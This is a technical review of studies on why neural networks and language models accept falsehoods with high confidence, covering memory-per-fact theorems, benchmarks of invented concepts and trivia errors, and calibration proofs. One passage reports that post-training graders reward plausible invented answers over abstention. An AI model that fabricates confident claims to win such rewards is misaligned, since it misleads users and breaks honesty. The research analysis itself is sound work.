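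The experiment is weaker evidence about memory. For a network with one parameter per fact, a KL of 1.8 bits per fact is also 1.8 bits per parameter, and Guo and Li estimate close to 2. But this is only a lower limit on memory, because the weights may hold information about the facts that doesn't show up in the scores. A network with 4 bits per fact in its weights could produce the same histograms and the same 12% excess. The experiment therefore tests how losses relate to scores, but not how memory relates to losses. Compressing the weights as far as possible without changing the scores would be an independent check, since the compressed size is an upper limit on memory.

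Guo and Li used the same random seed for every run, so nobody knows how much the excess varies with the choice of facts or the starting weights. An earlier version of their paper lists a learning rate ten times lower and a different initialisation, and describes the same tail. This suggests the tail is somewhat robust to those settings, unless both versions report the same runs and the later one only corrects the list.

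Another limitation is that half of every training batch consisted of labelled non-facts, which ordinary text rarely provides.

### Denser sets of facts

To test whether the result depends on facts being rare, Guo and Li shrank the universe while keeping the number of facts the same:

| Facts as a share of the universe | Fact weight | Measured KL (bits) | Minimum KL (bits) | Ratio | Predicted tail |
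|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1 | 1.810 | 1.612 | 1.12 | 33% |
| 0.003 | 4 | 1.575 | 1.313 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1.948 | 1.735 | 1.12 | 30% |
| 0.03 | 4 | 1.655 | 1.413 | 1.17 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.857 | 2.754 | 1.40 | – |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.949 | 2.040 | 1.45 | – |

The ratio barely changes between the first two densities but rises to 1.40 and 1.45 at a density of 0.3. Guo and Li attribute the rise to a change in optimisation away from the sparse limit. KL also no longer measures memory at that density, because an exact list of the facts would take only 2.94 bits per fact, less than the 3.86 bits the KL would imply at weight 1. The table therefore gives no predicted tail for these two runs.

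The lowest density conflicts with the description of the main experiment. Guo and Li say the main experiment has a density of about 0.003, which implies a universe of about 5 million strings. But 15,145 facts among all 26¹⁵ strings give a density of about 10⁻¹⁷. The version of the paper that added the density sweep still contains both figures.

The discrepancy hardly affects the minimum memory, because the correction for a finite universe is less than 0.005 bits per fact at a density of 0.003. It has a larger effect on how often non-facts appeared in training. In a universe of 5 million strings, each non-fact would appear about 90 times over 30,000 steps. At a density of 0.03, each would appear more than 900 times. Any high-confidence tail would then consist of strings that had repeatedly appeared in training with the label "false". If the universe contained all 26¹⁵ strings, almost none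 of the test non-facts would have appeared in training.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

The second set of experiments starts from Qwen3.5-2B, an open-weight language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. An adapter's rank determines its size. Rank 2 gives 104,448 trainable parameters here, and rank 4 gives 208,896.

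Each model had to recognise 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit identifiers or real ISBNs. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits. Guo and Li used rank 4 for the identifiers and both ranks for the ISBNs, each with fact weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, making twelve runs. They tested each model on all the facts and 20,000 non-facts.

The facts again clustered at a high score, along with some of the non-facts. The scores matched the predicted shape less closely than they did for the small transformers. The KL was 14% to 22% above the minimum, averaging about 18%.

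In one ISBN run with rank 4 and equal weights, the KL was 3.44 bits per fact. An excess of 14% to 22% over the minimum implies a minimum of 2.8 to 3.0 bits, which corresponds to a predicted tail of 12% to 14%. At 90% recall, the model must accept at least 5% of the false ISBNs, whatever the distribution of its scores.

Fine-tuning stored much less information per trainable parameter than training from scratch, averaging 0.27 bits at rank 2 and 0.17 bits at rank 4. The totals were about 28,200 and 35,500 bits, so doubling the adapter's size added only about a quarter more information. Guo and Li expected a low figure because an adapter can make only limited adjustments to a frozen model.

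Pretraining helped the model reach a low loss quickly. Because ISBNs and random identifiers had a similar excess over the minimum, Guo and Li conclude that pretraining doesn't measurably change the trade-off between memory and error. But the ratio of measured to minimum KL is a poor test of whether the model had already learned something about ISBNs. Such learning would raise the minimum KL by lowering the losses, and would also raise the measured KL, so the ratio could stay the same. Comparing the bits per fact for the two datasets at the same rank and fact weight would be more informative.

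### Networks trained only on true statements

Xu and colleagues trained transformers only on true statements, with no labelled non-facts, which is closer to how language models learn. Each statement has three parts, such as "Alice, father, Bob", and the network learns to predict each part from the ones before it. The confidence score is the probability the network assigns to the last part, given the first two.

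The main dataset has 24,704 atomic facts and 4,096 rules for deriving composite facts from them. The networks have 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters. The training data contained all the atomic facts and a share of the composite facts that varied from 25% to 95%. To make non-facts, Xu and colleagues replaced the last part of each atomic fact with every other entity in turn. With 32,768 entities, this makes about 809 million non-facts. They set the threshold at the lowest score of any true fact, atomic or composite, and counted the non-facts that reached it.

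Small and medium-sized networks generally accepted few non-facts only if the training data contained an intermediate share of composite facts. Larger networks were less sensitive to this share. In a separate comparison, networks that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more non-facts than networks of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256 rules, with the same number of training facts. This fits the prediction that rules and atomic facts compete for memory.

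Large enough networks made no false acceptances, which is compatible with the theorem because the universe is finite. Identifying one of 32,768 entities takes 15 bits, so about 370,000 bits are enough to record all the atomic facts exactly. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest network can store that much, so the atomic facts alone can't explain the smaller networks' false acceptances.

More rules could also increase false acceptances by lowering the threshold, without weakening the network's memory for atomic facts. The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring true fact, and the true facts include composite ones that were not in the training data. If a network fails to derive just one of these, the threshold can drop far enough to admit many non-facts. Xu and colleagues call their evidence qualitative and note that they didn't measure how the networks divided their memory.

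The scores also differ from those in Guo and Li's experiments because the probabilities of all possible endings add up to 1. If the network gives "Bob" a probability of 0.95 after "Alice, father", all the other names share the remaining 0.05. So a false acceptance can mean that a non-fact with a low score outranked a poorly learned fact. Counting these errors shows that the scores of facts and non-facts overlap, but not that the network was confident in falsehoods.

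### Wrong answers about facts seen in training

Wang, Xu and Guo report a related experiment on recall in *The Cost of Compression*. They fine-tuned language models on made-up names, each randomly paired with a digit from 0 to 9, then asked for each name's digit. Guessing gives an error rate of 90%. They varied the number of pairs and the rank of the LoRA adapter.

The table gives the error rates for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three seeds. The numbers in brackets are estimates of how many digits the model recalled beyond what guessing would achieve, assuming it either knew each digit or guessed.

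| Pairs in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% (480) | 3.2% (490) | 2.1% (500) |
| 2,048 | 11.8% (1,780) | 4.7% (1,940) | 3.0% (1,980) |
| 8,192 | 70.4% (1,780) | 38.2% (4,710) | 10.5% (7,240) |
| 28,672 | 88.4% (510) | 86.2% (1,210) | 71.2% (5,990) |

At rank 4, the model recalled about 1,780 digits whether it was trained on 2,048 pairs or 8,192, as if its memory were full. With 28,672 pairs, it recalled only about 510. Limited memory can't explain that drop, because the model could have kept the 1,780 digits and ignored the rest. The new pairs seem to have interfered with the old ones. *The Cost of Compression* names interference as one mechanism that could make additional facts harmful, and doesn't claim that the models use their memory optimally. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues in which removing some training data improved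 the memorisation of facts, which is consistent with interference.

The error rate on 8,192 questions was 44.7% when every question had its own random digit and 9.1% when ten questions depended on each digit. The derived answers still added errors. With 28,672 questions based on about 2,870 random digits, the error rate was 56.3%, higher than with 8,192 independent digits.

Rewording the question also made recall worse. After learning 2,048 pairs, a version of Qwen-32B fine-tuned on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong digit for 5.2% of direct questions, 19.6% of paraphrased ones and 23.8% of those that expressed the relation differently. The weights were the same each time, so an estimate of memory based on one form of question can miss information the model has stored, or count information it can't use in other contexts.

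These error rates include every reply other than the correct digit. They don't measure false acceptance, because the models didn't have to judge false pairs. A wrong digit shows that the model ranked it above the true one, but the model may have had little confidence in either.

### Estimates of storage per parameter

Guo and Li's estimate of nearly 2 bits per parameter matches an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained language models on synthetic biographies. According to the summary in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), those models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Guo and Li's fine-tuned models saw each fact 80 times, compared with 30,000 exposures for the small transformers, so limited exposure may partly explain the fine-tuned models' low storage.

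*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) also describes Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that reducing the precision of the weights to 8 bits hardly affected how much knowledge a model could store, while 4-bit models stored only about 0.7 bits per parameter. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

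If a model has one parameter per random fact and uses all its storage for those facts, these estimates correspond to very different tails:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Smallest tail at full recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 62% |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 25% |
| GPT-style models trained on random sequences | 3.6 | 8% |

The range of 2 to 4 bits in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* corresponds to tails of 25% to 6%. With ten parameters per fact, the same range gives tails of about 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion, so uncertainty about storage matters more for larger models.

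Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could perfectly learn a set of random three-part facts, using sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They therefore dispute the claim that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows only in proportion to its size, and attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

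A few parameters still can't hold an unlimited number of random facts. The logarithm describes the network's width, and the parameter count that grows slowly with that width excludes the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every entity and relation. In these experiments, the table gets longer as the number of facts grows. Since the other weights have finite precision and grow far more slowly than the number of facts, the table must eventually hold most of the information. Guo and Li's transformers lack this extra storage because their table covers only 26 letters and accounts for only 624 of the 15,145 parameters in the middle-sized network.

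With better training settings, networks the size of Guo and Li's small transformers might store more and accept fewer non-facts. Guo and Li list one learning rate and one schedule for all of these networks, while Basareh and colleagues tried 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three seeds per combination. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest possible tail for the middle-sized network would be 8%, compared with 29% at the 1.81 bits that Guo and Li measured.

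## High confidence in falsehoods among pretrained language models

Guo and Li trained their networks to accept or reject strings. Ordinary language models learn to continue text and answer questions, so studies of them rarely measure the high-confidence tail directly. Some studies count how often a model answers questions about things that don't exist, and others measure the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

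### Invented terms and events

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 non-existent concepts from parts of real ones. To make 36,901 technical terms, they blended pieces of existing words, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words in a real term with other real or blended words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,510 are names of events, works and places. Each joins a common phrase to a rarer one from the same category, as in the conference title "Methods in Intelligent Human".

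Next, they searched Dolma v1.7, a public collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, for each candidate. They discarded any candidate with an exact match in any of four capitalisation styles. Two human raters judged samples of the remaining candidates. Invented terms seemed about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, while invented names seemed as plausible but less specific.

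The models gave free-form answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer treated the concept as real. The share that did is a false-acceptance rate with no explicit threshold. Over the full set, this rate was 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The rate also depends heavily on the question. These figures are for a subset of 1,060 terms:

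| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |

The main weakness here is that these rates are based on models' answers rather than their confidence scores. A model may describe an invented term while giving that description a low probability, so the rates don't show what share of the invented terms scored as high as real ones. Recall also varies between models. Those that rejected the most invented concepts also tended to reject more of the common real ones, so part of their advantage is general caution.

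Some of the answers may be reasonable guesses. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" contains the name of a real drug, so a model could infer that it means a skin inflammation caused by levamisole. Without a caveat, that answer counts as a hallucination. Rejecting a concept also didn't guarantee a truthful answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 rejections and found false or invented claims about related things in 11 of them.

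### Invented people

Li and Shi (2026) obtained a seemingly opposite result in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. Their measure, NameRank, is the share of 36 models that recognise a given name. Each model receives the name, a short description such as the person's job and field, and an instruction to reply "unknown" if it doesn't recognise the name. A judge model gives credit only for a specific true fact that wasn't in the prompt.

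As a check, Li and Shi ran 45 invented names through the same procedure. The 41 names of people and artifacts, such as software projects, averaged 0.01, and the other four, which were titles of research papers, averaged 0.06. Li and Shi attribute the higher figure to descriptive titles, which let a model guess a paper's subject.

The scoring rule makes these low numbers almost inevitable. No specific fact about an invented person is true, so a detailed false biography scores 0, just as a refusal does. The null test therefore shows that the judge rarely credits fabrications, but not that the models rarely produce them. Li and Shi report that frontier models almost always refused or earned no credit, and that most of the remaining errors came from smaller open-weight models. But they give no refusal rate for the invented names, and they describe a group of models in the panel that never refuse.

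In a more informative second test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw pairs of names and had to choose the one they knew more about or answer "equal" or "neither". When one name was invented and the model knew the other, the invented name won or tied only once in 684 comparisons. When both were invented, the models answered "neither" 95% to 100% of the time.

This is good evidence against a large tail in those three models under that prompt, but the test used only 30 invented names, too few to show whether they have a small one. Even if a model rejected all 30, the 95% upper bound on its false-acceptance rate would be about 10%.

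The two studies' results may conflict less than they appear to. Li and Shi's prompts explicitly allow the model to admit ignorance, while most of Jung and Gonen's questions presuppose that the concept exists. Li and Shi also include newer and larger models. Testing the same models on both sets of names, with the same wording, would show how much of the gap remains.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

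Two studies do record a confidence score, but for wrong answers to trivia questions rather than for arbitrary non-facts. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can produce the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the work with more natural prompts. The procedure has three steps:

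1. Ask a question six times and keep it if all six answers are right.
2. Ask again with a different lead-in, and keep the question if the answer is now wrong.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and compare it with a threshold.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B output "polar bear" as Greenland's national animal, but output "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with a request for truthful and accurate responses.

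Both studies measured certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy, which reflects how much repeated answers differ in meaning. They set each certainty threshold at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both.

The earlier study used two lead-ins, one imitating a child asking for help with a school project and the other telling a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about a student who only needs to pass a test. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors exceeded the threshold. *HACK* used 56 lead-ins that were more realistic and found that the corresponding share was 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters,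 plus one Gemma model with 27 billion.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With realistic lead-ins, Mistral 7B gave wrong answers to 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer, and 17.6% of these errors were high-certainty by first-token probability, so it made confident errors on about 0.9% of the questions. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, the figures were 9.2% and 39.6%, or about 3.6% of the questions.

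The main weakness is the threshold. A threshold chosen to best separate two overlapping groups will usually leave some errors above it, and it need not be high. In one setting of the earlier study, it was a probability of only 0.5.

First-token probability can also be misleading. For example, Gemma 2 9B changed an answer from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". If the two words share a first token, that token's probability can't show which word the model was more likely to produce. Semantic entropy, which compares whole answers, gave lower figures for Mistral 7B, 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions.

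In Natural Questions, confident errors recurred across different lead-ins more than chance would explain. Their overlap averaged 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was also associated with higher certainty. About 20% of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model, and about the same share had a certainty of at least 0.9 in the tuned version.

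### Stated confidence and the top bin

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from the OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families how confident they were in their answers. Stated confidence was moderate for well-known facts and highest for plausible fabrications, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, so the models generally stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers.

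A different score, the entropy of the models' token probabilities, gave the opposite result. On a set of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.757, and fabrications tended to have higher entropy. Invented citations were an exception, with lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily produce a plausible reference in a familiar format, while recalling the details of a real one involves more uncertainty.

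So the inverted ranking is evidence only about models' stated confidence, and their token probabilities may still contain a useful signal. The AUC also doesn't measure the size of the high-confidence tail, since fabrications could outrank correct answers whether their stated confidence is 95% or 70%.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives confidence histograms for six models that checked 9,852 texts for hallucinations. GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and GPT-6 Luna made 47%. The other four models each made 10% to 30% of their errors in that range. For both GPT-6 models, errors and correct decisions both peaked in the highest confidence bin.

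GPT-6 Sol was this confident in 88% of all its decisions, and those decisions were roughly a third as likely to be wrong as the rest, so its confidence was somewhat informative. Its scores are less comparable with the other judges' scores because it wrote out its own probability estimates, while the others returned probabilities through their interfaces.

The bigger problem is that these errors include two kinds of mistake. A judge can miss a hallucination, which resembles accepting a non-fact, or raise a false alarm by flagging a text that doesn't contain one. The published error rates for factual contradictions imply that about nine in ten of GPT-6 Luna's errors, and three in four of GPT-6 Sol's, were false alarms. The histograms don't separate the two kinds of mistake, so these judges could have accepted only a small share of falsehoods with high confidence, even though their errors cluster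 at high confidence.

### How much limited memory could explain

The memory theorem predicts a high-confidence tail where a model holds few bits per fact, which should mostly affect rare facts. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Li and Shi asked their panel about 258 real news events and ranked the events by Wikipedia page views in the first year. For the least-read tenth, 61% of responses contained a recognised fact, 12% were refusals, and 27% were neither. For the most-read tenth, only 4% were neither. This remainder includes vague answers as well as fabrications, but it shrinks with exposure, as a memory limit would predict.

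Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with real ones that were either rare (at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus) or common (at least 500). They calculated rejection rates for 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type. The rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755) than with those for common ones (0.322). A memory limit could produce this pattern, but so could some models' tendency to answer questions about anything unfamiliar.

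Model size gives a less favourable result. If larger models hold more bits about each fact, they should accept fewer invented concepts. In the Qwen 3 family this held only up to a point:

| Parameters | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Events, works and places: where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.8% | 22.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 billion | 4.1% | 8.9% | 24.8% |
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
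| 14 billion | 3.2% | 8.0% | 16.1% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 13.7% | 43.1% |

In the Llama 3 family, the rate for the meaning of invented terms rose from 26% with 8 billion parameters to 51% with 70 billion.

Even the improvement up to 14 billion parameters is much smaller than expected from a simple memory calculation. At full recall, a tail of 16.8% corresponds to 2.6 bits per fact. If bits per fact grew in proportion to parameters, the 14-billion-parameter model would have about 21 bits per fact and would accept about 1 invented term in 2 million, but it accepted 1 in 31. Larger models may use their extra memory to store more facts instead of storing each one more precisely, and these rates aren't at fixed recall. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that memory alone sets the rate.

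The effect of wording is even harder to explain by missing memory. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 20B rejected 96% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but described 55% of them when asked what they meant. Unless the model also rejects most real terms when asked whether they exist, it has enough information to reject nearly all the invented ones, so something other than missing memory must have led it to describe 55% of them.

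The same reasoning applies to confident errors on questions a model can answer. Six correct answers out of six are strong evidence that the weights contain the right answer. A model nearly tied between a right and a wrong answer would seldom get all six right, because five random samples from an even split would all be right only 1 time in 32. The model fails to use this information when the lead-in is different.

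Simhi and colleagues tested this interpretation in *HACK* by shifting the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers, which adds no new facts. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models could answer, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between missing and unused knowledge, although most errors remained in both groups.

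### Falsehoods and habits learned after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train a model on example answers and on feedback about its own answers. This post-training can create confident falsehoods in at least two ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

A model can memorise a false statement from its training examples. If an example answer gives the wrong birthday for someone, training rewards the model for accepting that date, so the date belongs to the set the model is supposed to store. Extra memory then makes the model accept the wrong date more reliably. *HACK* mentions memorised misinformation in its classification of hallucinations, as a possible reason for high certainty without the right knowledge. However, it measures certainty only on questions the model can answer, which excludes such cases.

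Post-training can also teach a model to answer rather than abstain. Mason and Anand prove that a grader who sees only the text and doesn't have time to check a particular claim gives it the same reward whether it is true or invented. Training on that reward therefore can't teach the model to make the claim when it is true and abstain when it would be invented. They add that graders usually prefer a plausible answer to an abstention. The proof doesn't apply when graders have time to check the claim, as they often do when a developer prepares training data in advance.

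Jung and Gonen's results for specialised models show that further training can substantially change how often a model accepts invented terms. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. Two specialised versions of Mistral 7B accepted more invented terms than the original. BioMistral accepted 76% of the medical terms, compared with 67% for the original, and SaulLM accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64%. Each pair has about the same number of parameters, so capacity can't explain the changes. The comparison doesn't show which part of the further training caused them.

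### Measurements that could separate the causes

A more decisive study would measure tail mass against fact frequency and model size, with recall held fixed. It needs a family of models with public training data, so that researchers can count how often each fact appears. OLMo 7B, which Jung and Gonen included in their comparison with rare concepts, is a suitable starting point because its developers trained it on Dolma v1.7. The study could proceed as follows:

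1. Sort facts into groups by their number of appearances in the training data.
2. Make non-facts for each group by swapping answers between its facts, and look up any that the model accepts in case they are true.
3. Score both sets with several wordings, in models of several sizes, before and after post-training.
4. For each group and model, record the false-acceptance rate at 90% recall.

The possible causes predict different patterns:

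| Cause | Effect of fact frequency | Effect of model size | Effect of post-training | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little memory per fact | Larger tail for rare facts | Smaller tail, if larger models hold more bits per fact | Tail already present before it | Some tail remains under every wording |
| Stored fact not used | Tail also appears for common facts | No clear prediction | Can raise or lower the tail | Large changes |
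| Falsehood memorised in post-training | Tail follows the frequency of the falsehood | No reduction, possibly an increase | Tail appears only after it | Persists under many wordings |
| Habit of answering | Little effect at fixed recall | Little effect at fixed recall | Raises scores for facts and non-facts alike | Large effect on answers, little at fixed recall |

Holding recall fixed matters most for the last cause. If post-training raises every score by the same amount, the model answers more questions about invented things, but the threshold for that recall rises too, so the measured tail stays the same. A false-acceptance rate based only on whether the model answers, as in *PHANTOMBENCH*, can't distinguish this shift from a real loss of information.

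Frequency in ordinary text is an imperfect guide because common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Famous people, for example, appear in more varied sentences, which give a model more clues about them. A controlled experiment would insert random invented facts into the pretraining data 10, 100 or 1,000 times, then add a few known falsehoods to the post-training data of some copies of the model. Comparing the copies would show how much of the high-confidence tail comes from weak storage of the original facts and how much the model learned in post-training.

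## How accepted non-facts become false statements, and what reduces them

A model that accepts only a small share of non-facts can still make mostly false statements, because false candidates far outnumber true ones. Suppose a model accepts every true birthday it has stored, and accepts each wrong date with probability f, the false-acceptance rate. For each of these people, it accepts an average of 364 × f wrong dates as well as the true one.

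| False-acceptance rate | Wrong dates accepted per person | Share of accepted dates that are true | Chance that at least one wrong date passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 23 | 4% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6 | 22% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.36 | 73% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 96% | 4% |

For 99% of the accepted dates to be true, the rate would have to be about 1 in 36,000.

A model that compares all 365 dates can do better, because each person has only one birthday. If each false date has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the true date is the only one that passes for 69% of the stored people. A model that answers only when a single date passes never gives a stored person the wrong birthday. But it also states a birthday for 25% of strangers, whose birthdays were not in the training data, because exactly one date passes by chance. If half of the questions are about strangers, only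 73% of the model's answers are right, the same share as in the table.

### Confidence at a different base rate

A score s calibrated on equal numbers of facts and non-facts needs correcting when facts are rare. The corrected odds are s/(1 − s) times the odds that a random claim is a fact, which are 1 to 364 for birthdays. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 on the balanced mix, but 19 to 364 among all possible birthday claims, a probability of about 5%.

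The same correction explains the first row of the table. The optimal 4-bit model's shared score of 16/17 becomes odds of 16 to 364, so 4% of the claims with that score are true. For 95% confidence in a birthday, a model would need a balanced score of 0.99986, which the 16-bit number format in Guo and Li's experiments rounds to 1.

Xu and colleagues prove what calibration at the true base rate would guarantee. If the model accepts claims scored at least τ, at least a share τ of them are true. When facts make up a share ρ of the universe and recall is r, it follows that

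false-acceptance rate ≤ r × ρ(1 − τ) / ((1 − ρ)τ).

For birthdays and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 1 in 3,276 at full recall. But the guarantee doesn't cover how many facts the model will accept. After correction, the 4-bit model meets the guarantee by rejecting everything, since its highest score is 0.04.

A perfect tester is also calibrated in this sense, so a model can have calibrated true-or-false scores without making errors. Kalai and Vempala's theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate concerns the probability that a model generates each statement, not these scores.

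### From judging claims to generating answers

One objection to the birthday calculation is that a language model generates one answer rather than checking all 365 dates. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion without having to go through every possible one first. A model that accepts many falsehoods might do little harm if it rarely generates any of them.

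Kalai and colleagues connect the two tasks with a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. It works as follows:

1. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements.
2. Build a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random.
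3. Turn the language model into an "is it valid" classifier, which accepts a statement if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

The model's rate of generating errors is then at least

2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

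Because the test is balanced, twice the misclassification rate is f + (1 − r), where f is the false-acceptance rate and r is recall. The proof treats the two terms separately. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, so accepting a share f of all errors adds at least f to its error rate. The valid statements it rejects make up a share 1 − r of the training text, and the total probability it puts on all rejected statements must match that share to within δ. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their combined probability is at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the total falls on errors.

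The version for questions replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this is 2/364, since "I don't know" also counts as valid. Suppose the model knows nothing about a person and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. If the training text always gives a date, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

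*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, tests the inequality on three models that never hallucinate. The first reproduces the training distribution exactly. Its classifier can miss only very rare valid statements, and the term |V|/|E| accounts for those. The second always outputs "I don't know", so its classifier rejects almost every valid statement, but δ is close to 1 and cancels the bound. The third outputs a random valid statement, and its classifier makes no mistakes.

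The inequality holds for any model but is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. They show that δ equals the slope of the training loss when all probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If the slope weren't zero, a small rescaling would reduce the loss. Post-training optimises other goals, so this argument no longer applies. The reduction also assumes that questions come from the same distribution in training and in use.

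The reduction answers the objection only partly. With perfect recall and a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 16, it guarantees that at least 6% of the generated answers are wrong, but 96% would be wrong if the model picked at random from the accepted dates. The classifier's probability threshold is also just 0.3%, far below the confidence of a well-remembered fact. With an average of 4 bits of memory per person, a generator could instead store exact dates for 47% of the people, at 8.5 bits each, and answer correctly for those people.

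Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ for questions with one valid answer and no option to abstain. If each question has at least C possible answers, then at some threshold the generator's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the misclassification rate. They prove this by drawing the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that the classifier accepts each answer exactly as often as the model generates it. This version also holds after post-training, which makes abstention especially important.

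### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, those without post-training. Their counterexample is a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator that answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise outputs "I don't know". In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they add that abstaining can be easier for a small model. A model with no command of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with some command of it has to estimate its confidence.

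Guo and Li reply that abstaining on the right questions also takes memory, because the model must distinguish what it has stored from everything else. Suppose a model has to recall every stored birthday and say "I don't know" for 99% of strangers, who vastly outnumber the stored people. Their theorem implies that recognising the stored people takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per person. Storing each date takes another 8.5 bits. Each halving of the error rate on strangers takes one more bit per stored person.

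This problem doesn't arise in the Māori example because one rule covers every question in the language. No such rule separates people the model has stored facts about from people it hasn't, because their names look much the same.

The two positions are mathematically compatible. Kalai and colleagues' database stores each question in full and has no memory limit, while Guo and Li's impossibility result holds only in the sparse limit with a fixed memory budget per fact.

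The lower bounds also concern different errors. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem on arbitrary facts, memory is unlimited and errors come from facts missing from the training data. An algorithm they describe nearly matches the bound by memorising every answer it has seen and guessing only on the rest. In Guo and Li's closed world, errors come only from limited memory. Their bound doesn't require calibration, so post-training can't avoid it unless it changes how much the model stores.

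The theorem on arbitrary facts is also weaker for small datasets than its usual summary suggests. Its lower bound on the error rate includes a subtracted term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of a million examples are birthdays that appear only once, the minimum error rate it guarantees is below 8%, even with perfect calibration. With 100 million examples, the minimum is 18%.

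*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests how one-off facts relate to hallucination, using simple models that predict each item in a film record from the one before. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That final rate is half the minimum the bound sets for a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration also increased with the share of one-off facts.

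The remaining practical dispute is whether current models hallucinate mainly because they lack information or because training and evaluation reward them for guessing. The claim that models can abstain doesn't establish how many correct answers they would lose by abstaining, and Guo and Li's theorem doesn't show that large models are short of memory. Some of the evidence on remedies bears on this dispute.

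### Answering less often

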